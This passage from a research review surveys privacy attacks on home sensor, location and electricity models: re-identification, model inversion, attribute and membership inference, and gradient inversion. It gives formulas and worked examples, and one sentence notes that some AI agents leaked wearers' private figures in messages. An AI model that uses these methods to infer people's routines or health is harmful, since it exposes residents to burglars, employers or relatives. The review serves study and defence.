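Open-set tests are less common. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues ran one on heart recordings from about a hundred people. At their preferred cut-off, the model wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers and missed 12.8% of the people it should have matched. The attacker's recordings came from the same public data sets as the targets', so a real attacker with a different device would probably do worse.

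Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 named people, 10 of whom are in an anonymous data set. With the error rates for heart recordings, the attacker gets at most 9 correct matches and about 154 false ones, so 5% of the matches are right. With WristPrint's error rates for an hour of walking, the attacker gets about 9 correct matches and 17 false ones, so 35% are right. Neither set of matches is reliable enough to accuse anyone, but both narrow the search considerably.

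In *ARGUS*, Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (2026) identified people from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. They left 31 of their 154 participants out of training, and the system was only moderately good at recognising these 31 as strangers. More data about the person being tested should help, since in *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026), the system got better at detecting people who weren't enrolled as it received more samples of the user's movement, whether 22 or 170 people were enrolled.

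Closed-set results are still realistic for attackers who already know that the person is in the data, such as an employer who knows that a colleague took part in a particular study, or a relative who knows who lives in a home.

### Telling household members apart

Re-identification is easiest inside a household, where there are only a few candidates and the address may already be known. If a log comes from a home with one resident, anyone who knows the address can identify that person without matching records. In a shared home, they still have to work out which resident a reading belongs to.

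Location data can reveal a person's household without showing which resident they are. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), AI agents tried to identify 43 people from such data and fully identified 18. For two others, nobody could establish more than the household, because several people lived there. Recordings of how those residents walk could help tell them apart.

Results from large crowds suggest how well this might work. In the later-day test by Koffman and colleagues, the right person was in the top 5% of the list about half the time. Even if their position in the rest of the list were random the other half of the time, they would outrank a randomly chosen rival about 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That test used three minutes of walking, and a wristband records far more in a week. In *Activity-Free User Identification Using Wearables Based on Vision Techniques*,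 Sanchez Guinea, Heinrich and Mühlhäuser (2022) identified 23 people, far more than live in most households, from wrist movements during their ordinary routines. Accuracy was about 95%, where guessing would score 4%.

Wi-Fi signals could also identify people, without a wearable. Bhatia and colleagues identified the right person among 154 in 85% of one-minute recordings, and the right person was in the top five 99% of the time. In 62% of the errors on six-second recordings, the model confused people with neighbouring participant numbers, compared with about 1% expected by chance. If participants were numbered in the order they were recorded, the model had partly learned the conditions at the time of recording. In a second data set with six enrolled people and three rooms, a model trained in one room also worked poorly in another. This would be less of a problem in a home, where the router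 usually stays in one place.

In a home with only motion sensors, routines can help tell residents apart. Suppose a partner moves in with the example resident. The resident wakes at 06:52 on average, with a standard deviation of 9 minutes, and the partner at 07:40, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If wake times follow a normal distribution, somebody who gets up at 07:05 is about nine times as likely to be the resident as the partner. Over a few weeks, software could assign most first movements of the day to one of the two.

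None of these experiments tested that method in a real shared home, where it would make mistakes that the calculation doesn't account for. Couples wake each other, and guests and carers set off the same sensors. If a resident's partner starts getting up at night and the software attributes those movements to the resident, the resident's record will wrongly show disturbed sleep.

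## Why a model fitted to one household reveals more than a shared one

Re-identifying a coded record takes effort because somebody has to match it to a name. An attacker can usually skip that step with a personalised model, because the company running the service keeps it under a customer's account. We can also expect a personalised model to reveal more than a general one because it encodes the household's habits, it can outlast the readings it was trained on, and other people can learn something about the residents from its everyday outputs. The evidence for these last three reasons is uneven, and most of the measurements come from location traces and census records, not from homes.

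### Whose information leaks

Suppose an attacker extracts from a model the fact that somebody visits a cancer clinic every other Thursday. If the model learned from 10,000 people, the attacker still has to find out which of them it was, but if it learned from only one customer, the attacker already knows. Atrey and colleagues make this argument about location models, and it holds without experimental evidence as long as the model is linked to a name or an account. Storing the model under a code number would help a little, but software matches records to people using the same kind of habits that the model has learned.

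Shared models leak information about individuals too. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, trained seven models to predict people's next location, using phone data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese city. They compared each three-day trajectory in the training data with unseen trajectories of other people who moved in a similar way. A model that had learned only general patterns would rank the training trajectory in the top 10% of its comparison set about 10% of the time. One simple neural network did so for 67% of trajectories in Shenzhen, 22% in Shanghai and 89% in the Japanese city. Part of the excess may arise because the comparison trajectories can include places that rarely appeared in training, which any model would rate as unlikely.

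An attacker generally has to know something about a person already to use what a shared model has memorised about them. Kouam and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a trajectory, and others who knew only a home address and tried to find the workplace. Attackers tended to need fewer attempts when the model had memorised a trajectory more strongly, though the strength of this link varied between cities.

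Splitting a model into shared and personal parts does not remove the privacy risk. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) found with image and text data that the shared part alone can reveal whether a person's data was used in training.

### Habits as the source of accuracy

A shared language model that repeats a stranger's phone number is faulty, and it would work just as well without the number. Kouam and colleagues point out that location models are different, because their accuracy depends on the same information that ought to stay private. This applies even more strongly to a model of one household. The example resident's late-waking alert works only because the baseline contains that person's own wake times. If the baseline used population figures instead, the software would hold nothing private about the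 resident but would miss most late starts.

Atrey and colleagues' results show how much a model gains from learning one person's habits. The table gives the share of 100 students' next locations that each model predicted correctly:

| Location to predict | General model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building, first guess | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Building, within three guesses | 63.7% | 79.1% |
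| Wi-Fi access point, first guess | 28.0% | 48.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point, within three guesses | 34.4% | 66.5% |

The gain of 8 to 32 percentage points roughly measures how much information about a student the personalised model contained that the general model did not. The gain grew with the length of the record. The personalised model's first guess at the building was right 49.9% of the time after two weeks of data and 61.2% after eight.

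An attacker who has both the shared model and the one fitted to a household can compare them, and any differences come from that household's data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models are easier to attack when the attacker also has the general model they were tuned from.

People with regular lives seem to be the most exposed. Kouam and colleagues classed 9.5% of the Shenzhen users as "routiners", who move little and keep returning to the same places. The model memorised routiners' trajectories most strongly, and those of the people who roamed most widely much less. Older people who live alone and use home monitoring may well resemble the routiners, although these studies didn't test this.

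High accuracy doesn't always mean strong memorisation. Of the seven models in Shenzhen, the most accurate, whose first guess was right 92.7% of the time, was among those that memorised least. The least accurate, at 32.0%, memorised most. A shared model can become accurate by learning what many similar people do, but a model trained on one household can learn from other people only through the general model it started from.

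### After the household deletes its log

Four weeks of readings from the Simplications sensor kit come to nearly 10 million data points. A table of how likely the resident is to be home in each hour of the week has only 168 numbers, but it would be much more useful to a burglar because it shows when the home is likely to be empty.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a way to personalise a language model with only eight numbers per user, instead of a separate set of extra weights for each. Its ethics statement warns that these codes still need access controls. The numbers mean little without the shared components that interpret them, so a thief would need both, but the company that runs the service already has them.

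Any such summary, like the example household's baseline, remains after the log is deleted. Even a ten-day rolling baseline keeps its last values once the readings stop, because no new day replaces an old one. Those values stay accurate until the resident's routine changes.

Personalised models do, however, make it easier to remove one person's influence. In the system that Atrey and colleagues built, a company only has to delete that student's layer, whereas with a shared model it has to retrain the model or use techniques that try to erase the person's influence. The layer can also stay on the student's device, since training it took under seven seconds on a low-end processor, compared with 4.55 hours on a server for the general model. A personalised model may therefore expose less than a general model trained on everybody's pooled readings if it stays on a hub in the resident's home, and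 more if other people can copy or query it.

### Schedules and alerts as disclosures

Suppose the software messages a relative if the example resident is still in bed two standard deviations after the usual wake time. That is 07:10 with the personal baseline and 10:00 with the population's figures. The relative can tell from a 07:10 message that the resident is normally up by then, whereas a 10:00 message shows only that the resident is late by most people's standards. A thermostat that learns the household's hours reveals similar information. If it starts heating at 17:30 every weekday, anyone who can see the schedule in the app will conclude that the home is usually empty until about then.

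Other people can learn private things from what a personalised system does, even if it never states them. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) call this behavioural leakage in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*. They also describe compositional leakage, in which several harmless outputs become revealing together. For example, the heating might run all day every other Thursday, and a late-waking alert might follow the next day. Neither reveals much alone, but together they suggest a regular medical treatment. Salha-Galvan and Xu don't regard inference as a violation in itself, since personalisation depends on it. They ask whether the service needs a particular inference, and who gets to see the result.

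Their position paper reports no experiments, and measurements of this kind of leak are scarce. *AskWearables* (2026) tested AI agents that had access to a person's wearable data and wrote messages to other people, such as the wearer's manager. The three frontier models disclosed private figures in at most one of 20 runs under any condition, and almost all the leaks came from open-weight models. But the test counted only figures, so it would miss a message asking to move every Monday meeting to the afternoon, which reveals something about the wearer's Sunday nights.

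### How model inversion works

According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), the idea of working backwards from a model's outputs comes from a study of a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who knew a patient's recommended dose and some background facts could use the model to infer the patient's genetic markers. *Robust Privacy* calls this attribute inference and reserves "model inversion" for reconstructing typical training examples, but Atrey and colleagues use both terms for the attack below.

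The attacker knows an output *y* and wants the input that led to it. They feed each candidate input *x* into the model and note the confidence *c* that the model assigns to *y*. They multiply this by the prior *P*(*x*), which is how likely the candidate was before they consulted the model, and keep the candidate with the highest product:

guess = the *x* that maximises *P*(*x*) × *c*(*y* given *x*)

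Suppose the example resident's phone has a model that predicts the next place the resident will visit. An attacker knows that the resident arrived at a pharmacy on Tuesday evening and wants to know where they had been just before. There are three candidates:

| Previous place | Prior | Confidence in "pharmacy", personalised | Product | Confidence in "pharmacy", general | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
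| Office | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Gym | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Clinic | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Without any model, the attacker would guess the office. The general model leads to the same guess, because most people don't go to a pharmacy straight after a clinic. This resident often does, and the personalised model has learned it, so the clinic scores highest, with 66% of the total (0.040 out of 0.061).

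### The campus experiment

Atrey and colleagues ran this attack in 2021 on Wi-Fi logs recorded at a university campus between September and November 2019. They turned each student's connections into a series of visits, each with a building, start time, duration and day of the week. The models used two consecutive visits to predict the next location. The researchers trained the general model on 200 students and adapted it separately to each of 100 others.

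The attacker is the company that provides the app. It can query a student's personalised model and see the confidence for every location, but it can't see the student's location history, which stays on the phone. The company knows where the student is now, perhaps because the app has just used that location, and wants to infer where the student was before.

Trying every combination of place, time and duration took 82 hours for the 100 students and recovered the right building within three guesses 79.6% of the time. A faster method relies on students carrying their phones all day. Each visit then starts when the previous one ends, so the attacker can calculate some of the unknown values instead of guessing them. The attacker also skips any place to which the model assigns a probability below 1%. This method took 41 minutes and succeeded 77.6% of the time. A third method, which adjusts an invented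 input step by step until the model returns the known output, succeeded less than 16% of the time.

The attacker didn't need an accurate prior. A crude one, which gave 75% probability to the student's most common location and spread the rest evenly, made the attack 5 to 10% less effective. With no prior, the attack was clearly weaker.

The attack worked best on predictable students. At building level, the correlation between the accuracy of a student's model and the success of the attack was 0.80. The paper gives a p-value (the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance) of 0.029, about what seven data points would give. With 100 students it would be far smaller. The researchers probably correlated the averages of groups of students, which hide the variation between individuals, so the link for a single student could be much weaker.

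The attack recovered fewer locations among 2,956 single access points than among 150 buildings, and the correlation with predictability fell to 0.08. Inversion should succeed more often in a home, which has only a handful of rooms, but each success would mean less, because three different guesses among five rooms would include the right one 60% of the time by chance.

### Sharpening the confidence scores

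The same paper proposes a defence called Pelican. The attack relies on small differences in confidence, so Pelican exaggerates the large ones until the small ones disappear. It divides the model's raw scores *z* by a small number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

As *T* approaches zero, the model's confidence in the most likely location approaches 1 and its confidence in the others approaches 0, but their ranking stays the same. The user picks *T* and keeps it secret from the company. In the experiment, this cut the attack's success by 46–54% for the models adapted from the general one, and by 75% in the best case. Even with five guesses, the attacker recovered fewer than 40% of locations.

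In the pharmacy example, suppose that the personalised model gives 0.55 to home and 0.40 to the pharmacy after a clinic visit. With *T* = 0.01, the pharmacy's confidence falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the app rounds its scores, and the pharmacy is never the model's first choice, all three candidates show zero and the attacker has only the prior, which favours the office. If the app does not round them, the clinic still has by far the largest product, and anyone who guesses *T* can reverse the calculation completely.

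The protection therefore comes largely from rounding, but rounding also erases the second and third choices that the app may need for its recommendations. Atrey and colleagues note that the model stays accurate only if the app stores the scores precisely enough. They tested the defence against their original attack, and an attacker who expected the sharpening would probably do better.

### What the 78% leaves out

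Unlike home sensor readings, campus locations do not directly reveal anything about sleep, cooking or health. The experiment also lacks two comparisons that would show how much of the 78% comes from personalisation.

Atrey and colleagues tested the model without a prior, but did not report how well the prior does without the model. The prior alone could do very well. If 40% of a student's visits are to a dormitory, 20% to the library and 15% to a dining hall, guessing those three every time would include the correct location 75% of the time. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states more generally that a test of attribute inference should measure what the attacker gains beyond what population frequencies or ordinary guesswork already provide.

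Two of the results hint, but do not establish, that much of the attack's success came from the prior. An attacker who knew only the current location did as well as one who also knew an earlier visit, although the extra visit should have helped if the attack relied mainly on the sequence of movements. At the access-point level, sharpening the scores did not reduce the success of the first guess, which may mean that the finer differences in confidence contributed nothing to it.

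The other missing comparison is the same attack on the general model. That model predicted the right building within three guesses 63.7% of the time, so inverting it with the same student's prior might have recovered many of the same locations. The 78% figure therefore measures how much a well-placed company could recover from a personalised model, but not how much less it could have recovered from the general one.

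### Prediction or leakage?

A broader objection is that attribute inference may be ordinary prediction under another name. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks on a trained model with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the values that usually go with it. The imputation used no access to the model under attack. These are the accuracies on census and Texas hospital records:

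| Method | Gender (census) | Race (census) | Gender (hospital) | Ethnicity (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence weighted by a prior | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The last row uses the same kind of calculation as the pharmacy example. The attack beat imputation by only one to five points, and without the prior it often did worse than guessing the most common value. Most of the apparent leak came from knowledge about the population.

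Some inferences about a person don't require a personalised model. *Idiobionics* (2026) tested whether the motion sensors in a bionic arm could expose what the wearer was doing. The researchers fine-tuned a public model on data from eleven people and used it to infer the activities of a twelfth, whose data it had never seen. They repeated this for each participant, and average accuracy was 83%.

Another version of the objection is that exact attribute inference often fails. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) examined attackers who use membership inference to fill in a missing value, by testing which completed record was probably in the training data. They found that this fails even on models that are otherwise vulnerable to membership inference, because the model responds almost identically to two records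 that differ in a single value.

Guessing hidden attributes approximately is easier than guessing them exactly. In an earlier version of the work, *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, Zhao and Bhaskar (2019) hid 15 yes-or-no features from each record in a set of location check-ins. Random guessing gets 7.5 of the 15 wrong on average, and their attack got about 6.5 wrong. In the 2021 paper, approximate guesses improved as models became more overfitted, meaning that they fit their training data much better than new data.

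Overfitting is a danger with one person's data because there is so little of it. When Atrey and colleagues trained a model from scratch on two weeks of a student's visits, it predicted 86.8% of the training visits correctly but only 46.9% of new ones. When they instead added a layer to the general model, it predicted 67.7% of the training visits and 49.9% of new ones. The way a company personalises its model may therefore affect how much the model reveals about particular days.

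Given these findings, an attacker is unlikely to recover exact details from a household model, such as the minute at which the resident got up on 3 March. Kouam and colleagues found something similar for movement. Their models memorised long-term patterns of places far more strongly than the exact order of stops over a few hours. But an approximate answer is often enough to harm privacy. Someone who infers that the resident gets up at about ten to seven has learned the habit, even if the true time on a given day was 06:47.

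In a general model, the patterns in the training data describe a population, so it makes sense to subtract them before calling anything a leak. This reasoning is much weaker for a model of one person, because the patterns describe the resident's own days and are themselves private information. Someone who wants to know where the resident was last Tuesday could use those patterns to guess, so it hardly matters whether that day was in the training data.

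Jayaraman and Evans's own results support this reply. They asked each method to name the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, and varied how many other records the attacker had for learning the general patterns. The table shows the share of the 100 that were correct:

| Records the attacker had | Imputation without the model | Attack using the model's outputs | Attack using the model's internals |
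|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 50 records roughly doubled their success by looking inside the model, because it supplied the patterns they lacked. An attacker with plenty of data gained almost nothing from it. By the same logic, a utility with years of a household's readings would learn little from a model fitted to them, while a landlord, an ex-partner or a thief who has never seen the readings would learn a great deal.

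### Direct comparisons

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) gives the best comparison between a model fitted to one data holder and a shared one. The models predict a number, such as a person's income, from facts about them. The attacker knows the income and every fact except one, tries both possible values of the missing fact, and keeps the one that gives the better prediction. In a first test, this attack was up to 30 percentage points more accurate on a model trained only on one participant's records than on the shared model.

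For linear models, they also proved why a better fit leaks more. If *E* is the model's mean squared error on the target's data and *θ* is how much the hidden yes-or-no attribute changes the prediction, then

accuracy of the attack ≥ 1 − 4*E*/*θ*²

Suppose a model predicts the example household's daily electricity use from the weather and from whether anyone stayed home that day, which adds 4 kilowatt-hours. Fitted to this household, its mean squared error is 0.4, so an attacker who knows the weather and the daily totals can tell the days at home from the days out with an accuracy of at least 1 − 1.6/16, or 90%. A shared model with the same 4-kilowatt-hour effect but an error of 3 on this household guarantees only 25%, which is worse than tossing a coin and so guarantees nothing. (The attack might still do better than its guarantee.)

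The experiments used neural networks and three sets of records. The table compares the attack on a shared model that had made one more pass over a participant's data with the attack on a model fitted to that participant as closely as possible:

| Records | Hidden attribute | Shared model, lightly adapted | Model fitted to one participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, Louisiana | Gender | 75.3% | 94.3% |
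| Census, 51 regions | Gender | 55.8% | 78.3% |
| Medical costs | Smoking | 95.9% | 96.8% |

The 51-region test, in the middle row, is the most informative. The way the Louisiana records were split made gender and income unusually closely related within each participant's data, which helps any attack. In the medical data, smoking status was easy to infer from either model, and guessing that nobody smokes would also score well because most people don't. In the 51-region test, attacks on lightly adapted models did little better than a coin toss, while attacks on fully fitted models did much better. Participants with less data were also easier to attack, which suggests a higher risk for single households.

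These numbers may not apply directly to homes, because each "participant" held many people's records, whereas a household model learns from many days of the same few people. In preliminary tests, Diana and colleagues also found signs that attacking the model itself works less well when it returns a category instead of a number, so their result may apply better to energy forecasts than to activity recognition.

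*FedeCouple* (2025) reports a smaller comparison that supports the same conclusion. When participants in federated learning sent the server a personalised final layer, the server could reconstruct their data more accurately than when they trained a fully shared model. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning* (2025) asserts a trade-off between the degree of personalisation and vulnerability to attack, but leaves measuring it to later work.

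No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run model inversion on a model personalised to one person's home activity or health data and compared the results with those from the general model. Among the nearest studies, Kouam and colleagues audited shared location models, while *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) and *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) attacked health models trained on many patients. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) studied a personalised home assistant, but its simulated attacker inferred activities from the commands that reached a cloud service rather than inverting the assistant's model.

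## Leaks from shared training and from on-device processing

A company can avoid holding a separate model of every household by training one model on many homes. It can also leave the sensor readings in the home, either by having each home compute its own contribution to the shared model or by running a finished model on the device and sending out only its results. All of these arrangements reduce what the company collects, but researchers have found information about individual people in the shared models, the contributions and the results.

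### Testing whether a model trained on somebody's data

Membership inference tests whether a given record or person was in a model's training data. It is possible because models usually make smaller errors on data they trained on. The simplest version sets a threshold and treats every record with an error below it as training data. This works badly because some records are easy for any model to predict. If the example resident goes on holiday for a week, consumption is almost flat, and a forecasting model will predict that week well even if it never trained on it.

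Shadow models correct for this. An attacker trains dozens of imitations of the model under attack, with the same design and similar data, and includes the record in question in the training data of about half of them. This shows how large the error on that record usually is with and without training on it. The likelihood-ratio attack treats the two sets of errors as normal distributions, with mean *μ₁* and standard deviation *σ₁* for the models that trained on the record and *μ₀* and *σ₀* for the others. It then compares how well each distribution explains the real model's error *s*:

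score = *p*(*s*; *μ₁*, *σ₁*) / *p*(*s*; *μ₀*, *σ₀*)

Suppose an attacker tests two weeks of the example household's meter readings against an electricity forecasting model:

| Week | Shadow models that trained on it | Shadow models that did not | Real model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.8 |
| Holiday week | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

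The error on the ordinary week is nearly five times as likely if the model trained on that week than if it did not, while the error on the holiday week is almost no evidence either way. A simple threshold would pick the holiday week because its error is lower.

Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that the attack requires training tens to hundreds of extra models, each needing as much computation as the original. They also found that the most exposed records in image classifiers were those a model would predict badly if it had not trained on them. A record with many near-duplicates in the training data is safer, because the model would behave the same without it. If this holds for sensor data, which they did not test, the most exposed households are those unlike the others in the training data. Such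 a household can still have a very regular routine, like that of a night worker with fixed shifts.

### Forecasting electricity use and brain activity

In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Johansson, Olsson and colleagues attacked models that predict the next 20 values of a series from the previous 100. One data set held about 20 months of hourly electricity readings per customer. The other held one minute per patient of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. In each run, they trained a model on data from 20 people, used 20 others whose data had not trained it as outsiders, and trained 64 shadow models.

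They tested for membership at two levels. A record-level test checks whether one window of 120 values was in the training data. A user-level test checks whether a person's data were, by multiplying the scores of all that person's windows. Twenty windows with a weak score of 1.5 each give a product of about 3,300. Multiplying assumes that the windows are independent, but neighbouring windows here share 119 of their 120 values. The product is useful for ranking people, but it greatly overstates the odds of membership.

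The table shows the best result among the attacks tested. N-HiTS is a recent forecasting network, and LSTM is an older recurrent network, which processes a series step by step.

| Data and model | Windows identified, with 0.1% false positives | People identified, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23% | 100% |
| EEG, LSTM | 4% | 41% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 7% | 73% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 5% | 38% |

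User-level tests did far better than record-level ones, so an audit of single records alone can miss most of the risk. Most versions of the attack identified every participant when N-HiTS forecast EEG data. They never did so for electricity data, where the best result also varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

"No false positives" is a weaker standard than it looks because each run had only 20 outsiders. The threshold sits just above the highest-scoring outsider, so another outsider would exceed it about 1 time in 21, a false-positive rate of nearly 5%.

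The attackers in the table were also unusually well informed. They had the readings of all 40 candidates, including the 20 real participants, and could train shadow models on them. Attackers who could train shadow models only on other people's data identified at most 42% of the EEG patients and 13% of the electricity customers.

The data make these results weaker evidence about homes. The EEG attack used the same minute of recording that the model had trained on, so part of its success could come from how the electrodes were positioned that day. Most of the electricity customers were probably businesses or large buildings, although the paper describes them as households. It included only customers averaging between 200 and 2,000 kilowatt-hours per hour, and an ordinary home uses less than one.

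Johansson and colleagues also found that the attacks became less successful as the training group grew from 10 to 40 people. A utility's model trained on thousands of homes is therefore likely to be less exposed than one trained on a small clinical trial or a single apartment block. Longer forecasts made single windows easier to identify, probably because the attacker has more predicted values to compare with the real ones. When the attacks targeted a person rather than a single window, one kept improving with longer forecasts, while the other two peaked at about 20 hours.

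### Filling in missing meter readings

Meters sometimes fail to report, so utilities use imputation models to fill the gaps from the surrounding readings. *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) describes attacks on such models using one month of half-hourly data per household from a set of 5,567 London homes. Two of the three researchers work for the French electricity company EDF.

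Their attack needs only one comparison model instead of dozens. The attacker takes a household's month, hides one day and asks both the model under attack and a reference model to fill it in. The reference model has similar accuracy but did not train on the private data. The attacker then divides one error by the other:

*R* = error of the model under attack / error of the reference model

A low *R* suggests that the model was trained on this household's data. The error is measured by elastic matching, so a reconstructed peak that is slightly early or late adds little to it.

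They tested three neural-network designs, each in two situations. In the first, the company trains its model from scratch. In the second, it takes a model trained on public data and fine-tunes it on private data. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the share of training households identified when the attack may wrongly flag 10% of the others:

| Design | From scratch: AUROC | From scratch: identified | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Fine-tuned: identified |
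|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAITS | 0.71 | 26% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Transformer | 0.68 | 25% | 0.90 | 73% |
| iTransformer | 0.65 | 19% | 0.85 | 72% |

Using the error alone, without the reference model, gave an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. The results for fine-tuned models matter most for personalised models, which companies often make by fine-tuning. As in *LoRA-Leak*, the attacker has the starting model to compare with. A false-positive rate of 10% is still too high for large searches.

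Taleb and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use the model to learn what happened in a hidden 12-hour stretch. The attacker has the model fill in the stretch and looks for peaks in consumption, which might come from cooking or a shower. With the SAITS design, 78% of the inferred peaks were real (the attack's precision), compared with 43% for an otherwise identical model trained on other households. The 35-point gap is an estimate of how much the model leaked because it was trained on these particular homes.

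Precision rose to about 90% when the attacker first ranked the households by membership score and attacked only the top quarter. The researchers did not include fine-tuning in this test, so the rise comes from choosing more exposed households.

These numbers probably overstate the risk to an average household, because even the 78% comes from homes that the membership attack had already identified. The 43% is also easy to reach, because the study counts every half-hour within an hour of a peak as a correct answer. If a 12-hour stretch has two well-separated peaks, 10 of its 24 half-hours count, so answering "peak" every time would be right 42% of the time.

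Like the campus experiment, this one lacks a stronger comparison with how well somebody could guess the hidden peaks from the rest of the month without a model.

### When membership matters

Learning that a model was trained on someone's data does no harm if anyone could have guessed it. If a utility trains its forecasting model on all its customers' data, an attack that detects a person's data in the training set reveals only that the person is a customer. It is just as easy to guess whose data trained a personalised model stored under a customer's account.

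Membership in the training data is sensitive when the training group shares a private trait. If a model was trained only on the homes of people with dementia, anyone who can show that a particular home was included learns that someone there probably has dementia. The attacker in all of these experiments already holds readings from the person, so the main worry is a party with many people's readings but no medical information, such as an energy supplier or a watch manufacturer.

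Suppose a supplier has the readings of 10,000 customers, 100 of whom took part in a dementia study. With the best electricity result above, and a false-positive rate of one in 21, the supplier would correctly flag 73 participants and wrongly flag about 471 other customers. Only 13% of the flagged customers would be participants. A flag would be too unreliable to establish a diagnosis, but a flagged customer would still be 13 times as likely as the average customer to have been in the study.

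A successful membership attack can also be a sign of other leaks. In the London experiments, a household's membership score correlated with how precisely the attacker could infer its hidden peaks (0.57 to 0.71, depending on the design), though the reported p-values suggest that each correlation is based on only about 15 data points. An auditor can also run a membership attack to check whether a model still carries traces of a household that asked for its data to be deleted.

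### One round of federated learning

Attacks on a finished model have to work from its predictions. Federated learning gives the company that runs the training more to work with, because each home sends it a separate update. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model, with weights *W*, to the participating homes.
2. The device in each home runs the model on a batch of its own readings and compares the forecasts with what actually happened.
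3. The device calculates the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly.
4. The device sends the gradient to the server, and the readings stay in the home.
5. The server averages the gradients from all *K* homes and moves the weights a small step *α* in the direction that reduces the error:

*W*(new) = *W* − *α* × (1/*K*) × Σ ∇*W_k*

The server and the homes then repeat the process. In a common variant, each home trains for several passes over its data and sends back the changed weights.

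A gradient can contain the readings almost directly. Suppose a very small model forecasts the example household's next half-hour of consumption as *w* × *x* + *b*, where *x* is the last half-hour's consumption, *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1. The household used 0.4 kilowatt-hours in the last half-hour, so the model forecast 0.3 for the next, but the household used 0.7. If the training minimises the squared error, the gradient for *b* is 2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.8, and the gradient for *w* is −0.8 × *x* = −0.32.

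The server receives only these two numbers. It divides −0.32 by −0.8 to get the first reading, 0.4. It can then calculate the forecast, 0.3, and subtract half of −0.8 to get the second reading, 0.7. Larger batches protect the home better. If the home had averaged the gradients of two pairs of readings, the server would still receive two numbers but would have to solve for four unknowns, so many different readings would fit.

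### Gradient inversion on meter data

Larger networks rarely allow such a simple division, so attackers treat gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from updates, as an optimisation problem. The server invents a series of past readings *x̃* and a series of following readings *ỹ*, and calculates the gradient that the model *f* would have produced from them:

∇*W̃* = ∂*L*(*f*(*x̃*, *W*), *ỹ*) / ∂*W*

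Here *L* is the training error. The server then adjusts the invented readings, step by step, until this gradient is as close as possible to the one that the home sent:

(*x\**, *y\**) = the *x̃* and *ỹ* that minimise *D*(∇*W̃*, ∇*W*)

*D* measures the distance between the two gradients. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to forecasting models. It adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients, and penalises invented readings that differ from those at the same time a day earlier or stray from a straight trend line. A second model, trained on similar data, estimates a plausible range for the readings, and the attack penalises values outside it.

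The researchers tested the attack on three electricity data sets, including the London meters and the Portuguese customers from the forecasting study, and on air-quality measurements. For the electricity data, the model predicted one day from the day before, and the attacker tried to recover both. They measured the error with a score called sMAPE, which runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 2. These are the results for the earlier day in the London data, with one pair of days per update:

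| Network | Best earlier attack | *TS-Inverse* |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.00008 | 0.000006 |
| Convolutional | 0.027 | 0.00008 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.743 | 0.194 |

An earlier attack had already recovered the day's readings almost exactly from the simplest network, so the improvement makes no difference to the household in that case. It matters for the temporal convolutional network, which is trained with parts randomly switched off. For that network, an error of 0.743 means a typical reconstructed reading is wrong by more than a factor of two, and 0.194 means it is wrong by about a fifth.

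Meijer and colleagues summarise the attack's error as two to ten times lower than that of earlier attacks. On this harder network, the error for the earlier day was 1.4 to 4 times lower across the four data sets, and the improvement for the following day was much larger.

The attack weakened as batches grew. With the extra penalties switched off, the error on the London data rose from 0.21 with one pair of days per update to 0.28 with two and 0.78 with four. The penalties restored some of the lost accuracy. On the Portuguese data, with four pairs, the penalty for differing from the day before cut the error from 0.52 to 0.16. That penalty works because, for most customers, one day resembles the next. It pulls unusual days towards the household's routine, so the attack should recover the routine better than it recovers those days.

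Recurrent networks were harder to attack because they compress a series into a running summary, and many different series can lead to the same summary. The attack recovered the general trend but no detail when the whole forecasting model was recurrent, though it could still recover the following day's data when only the first part of the model was.

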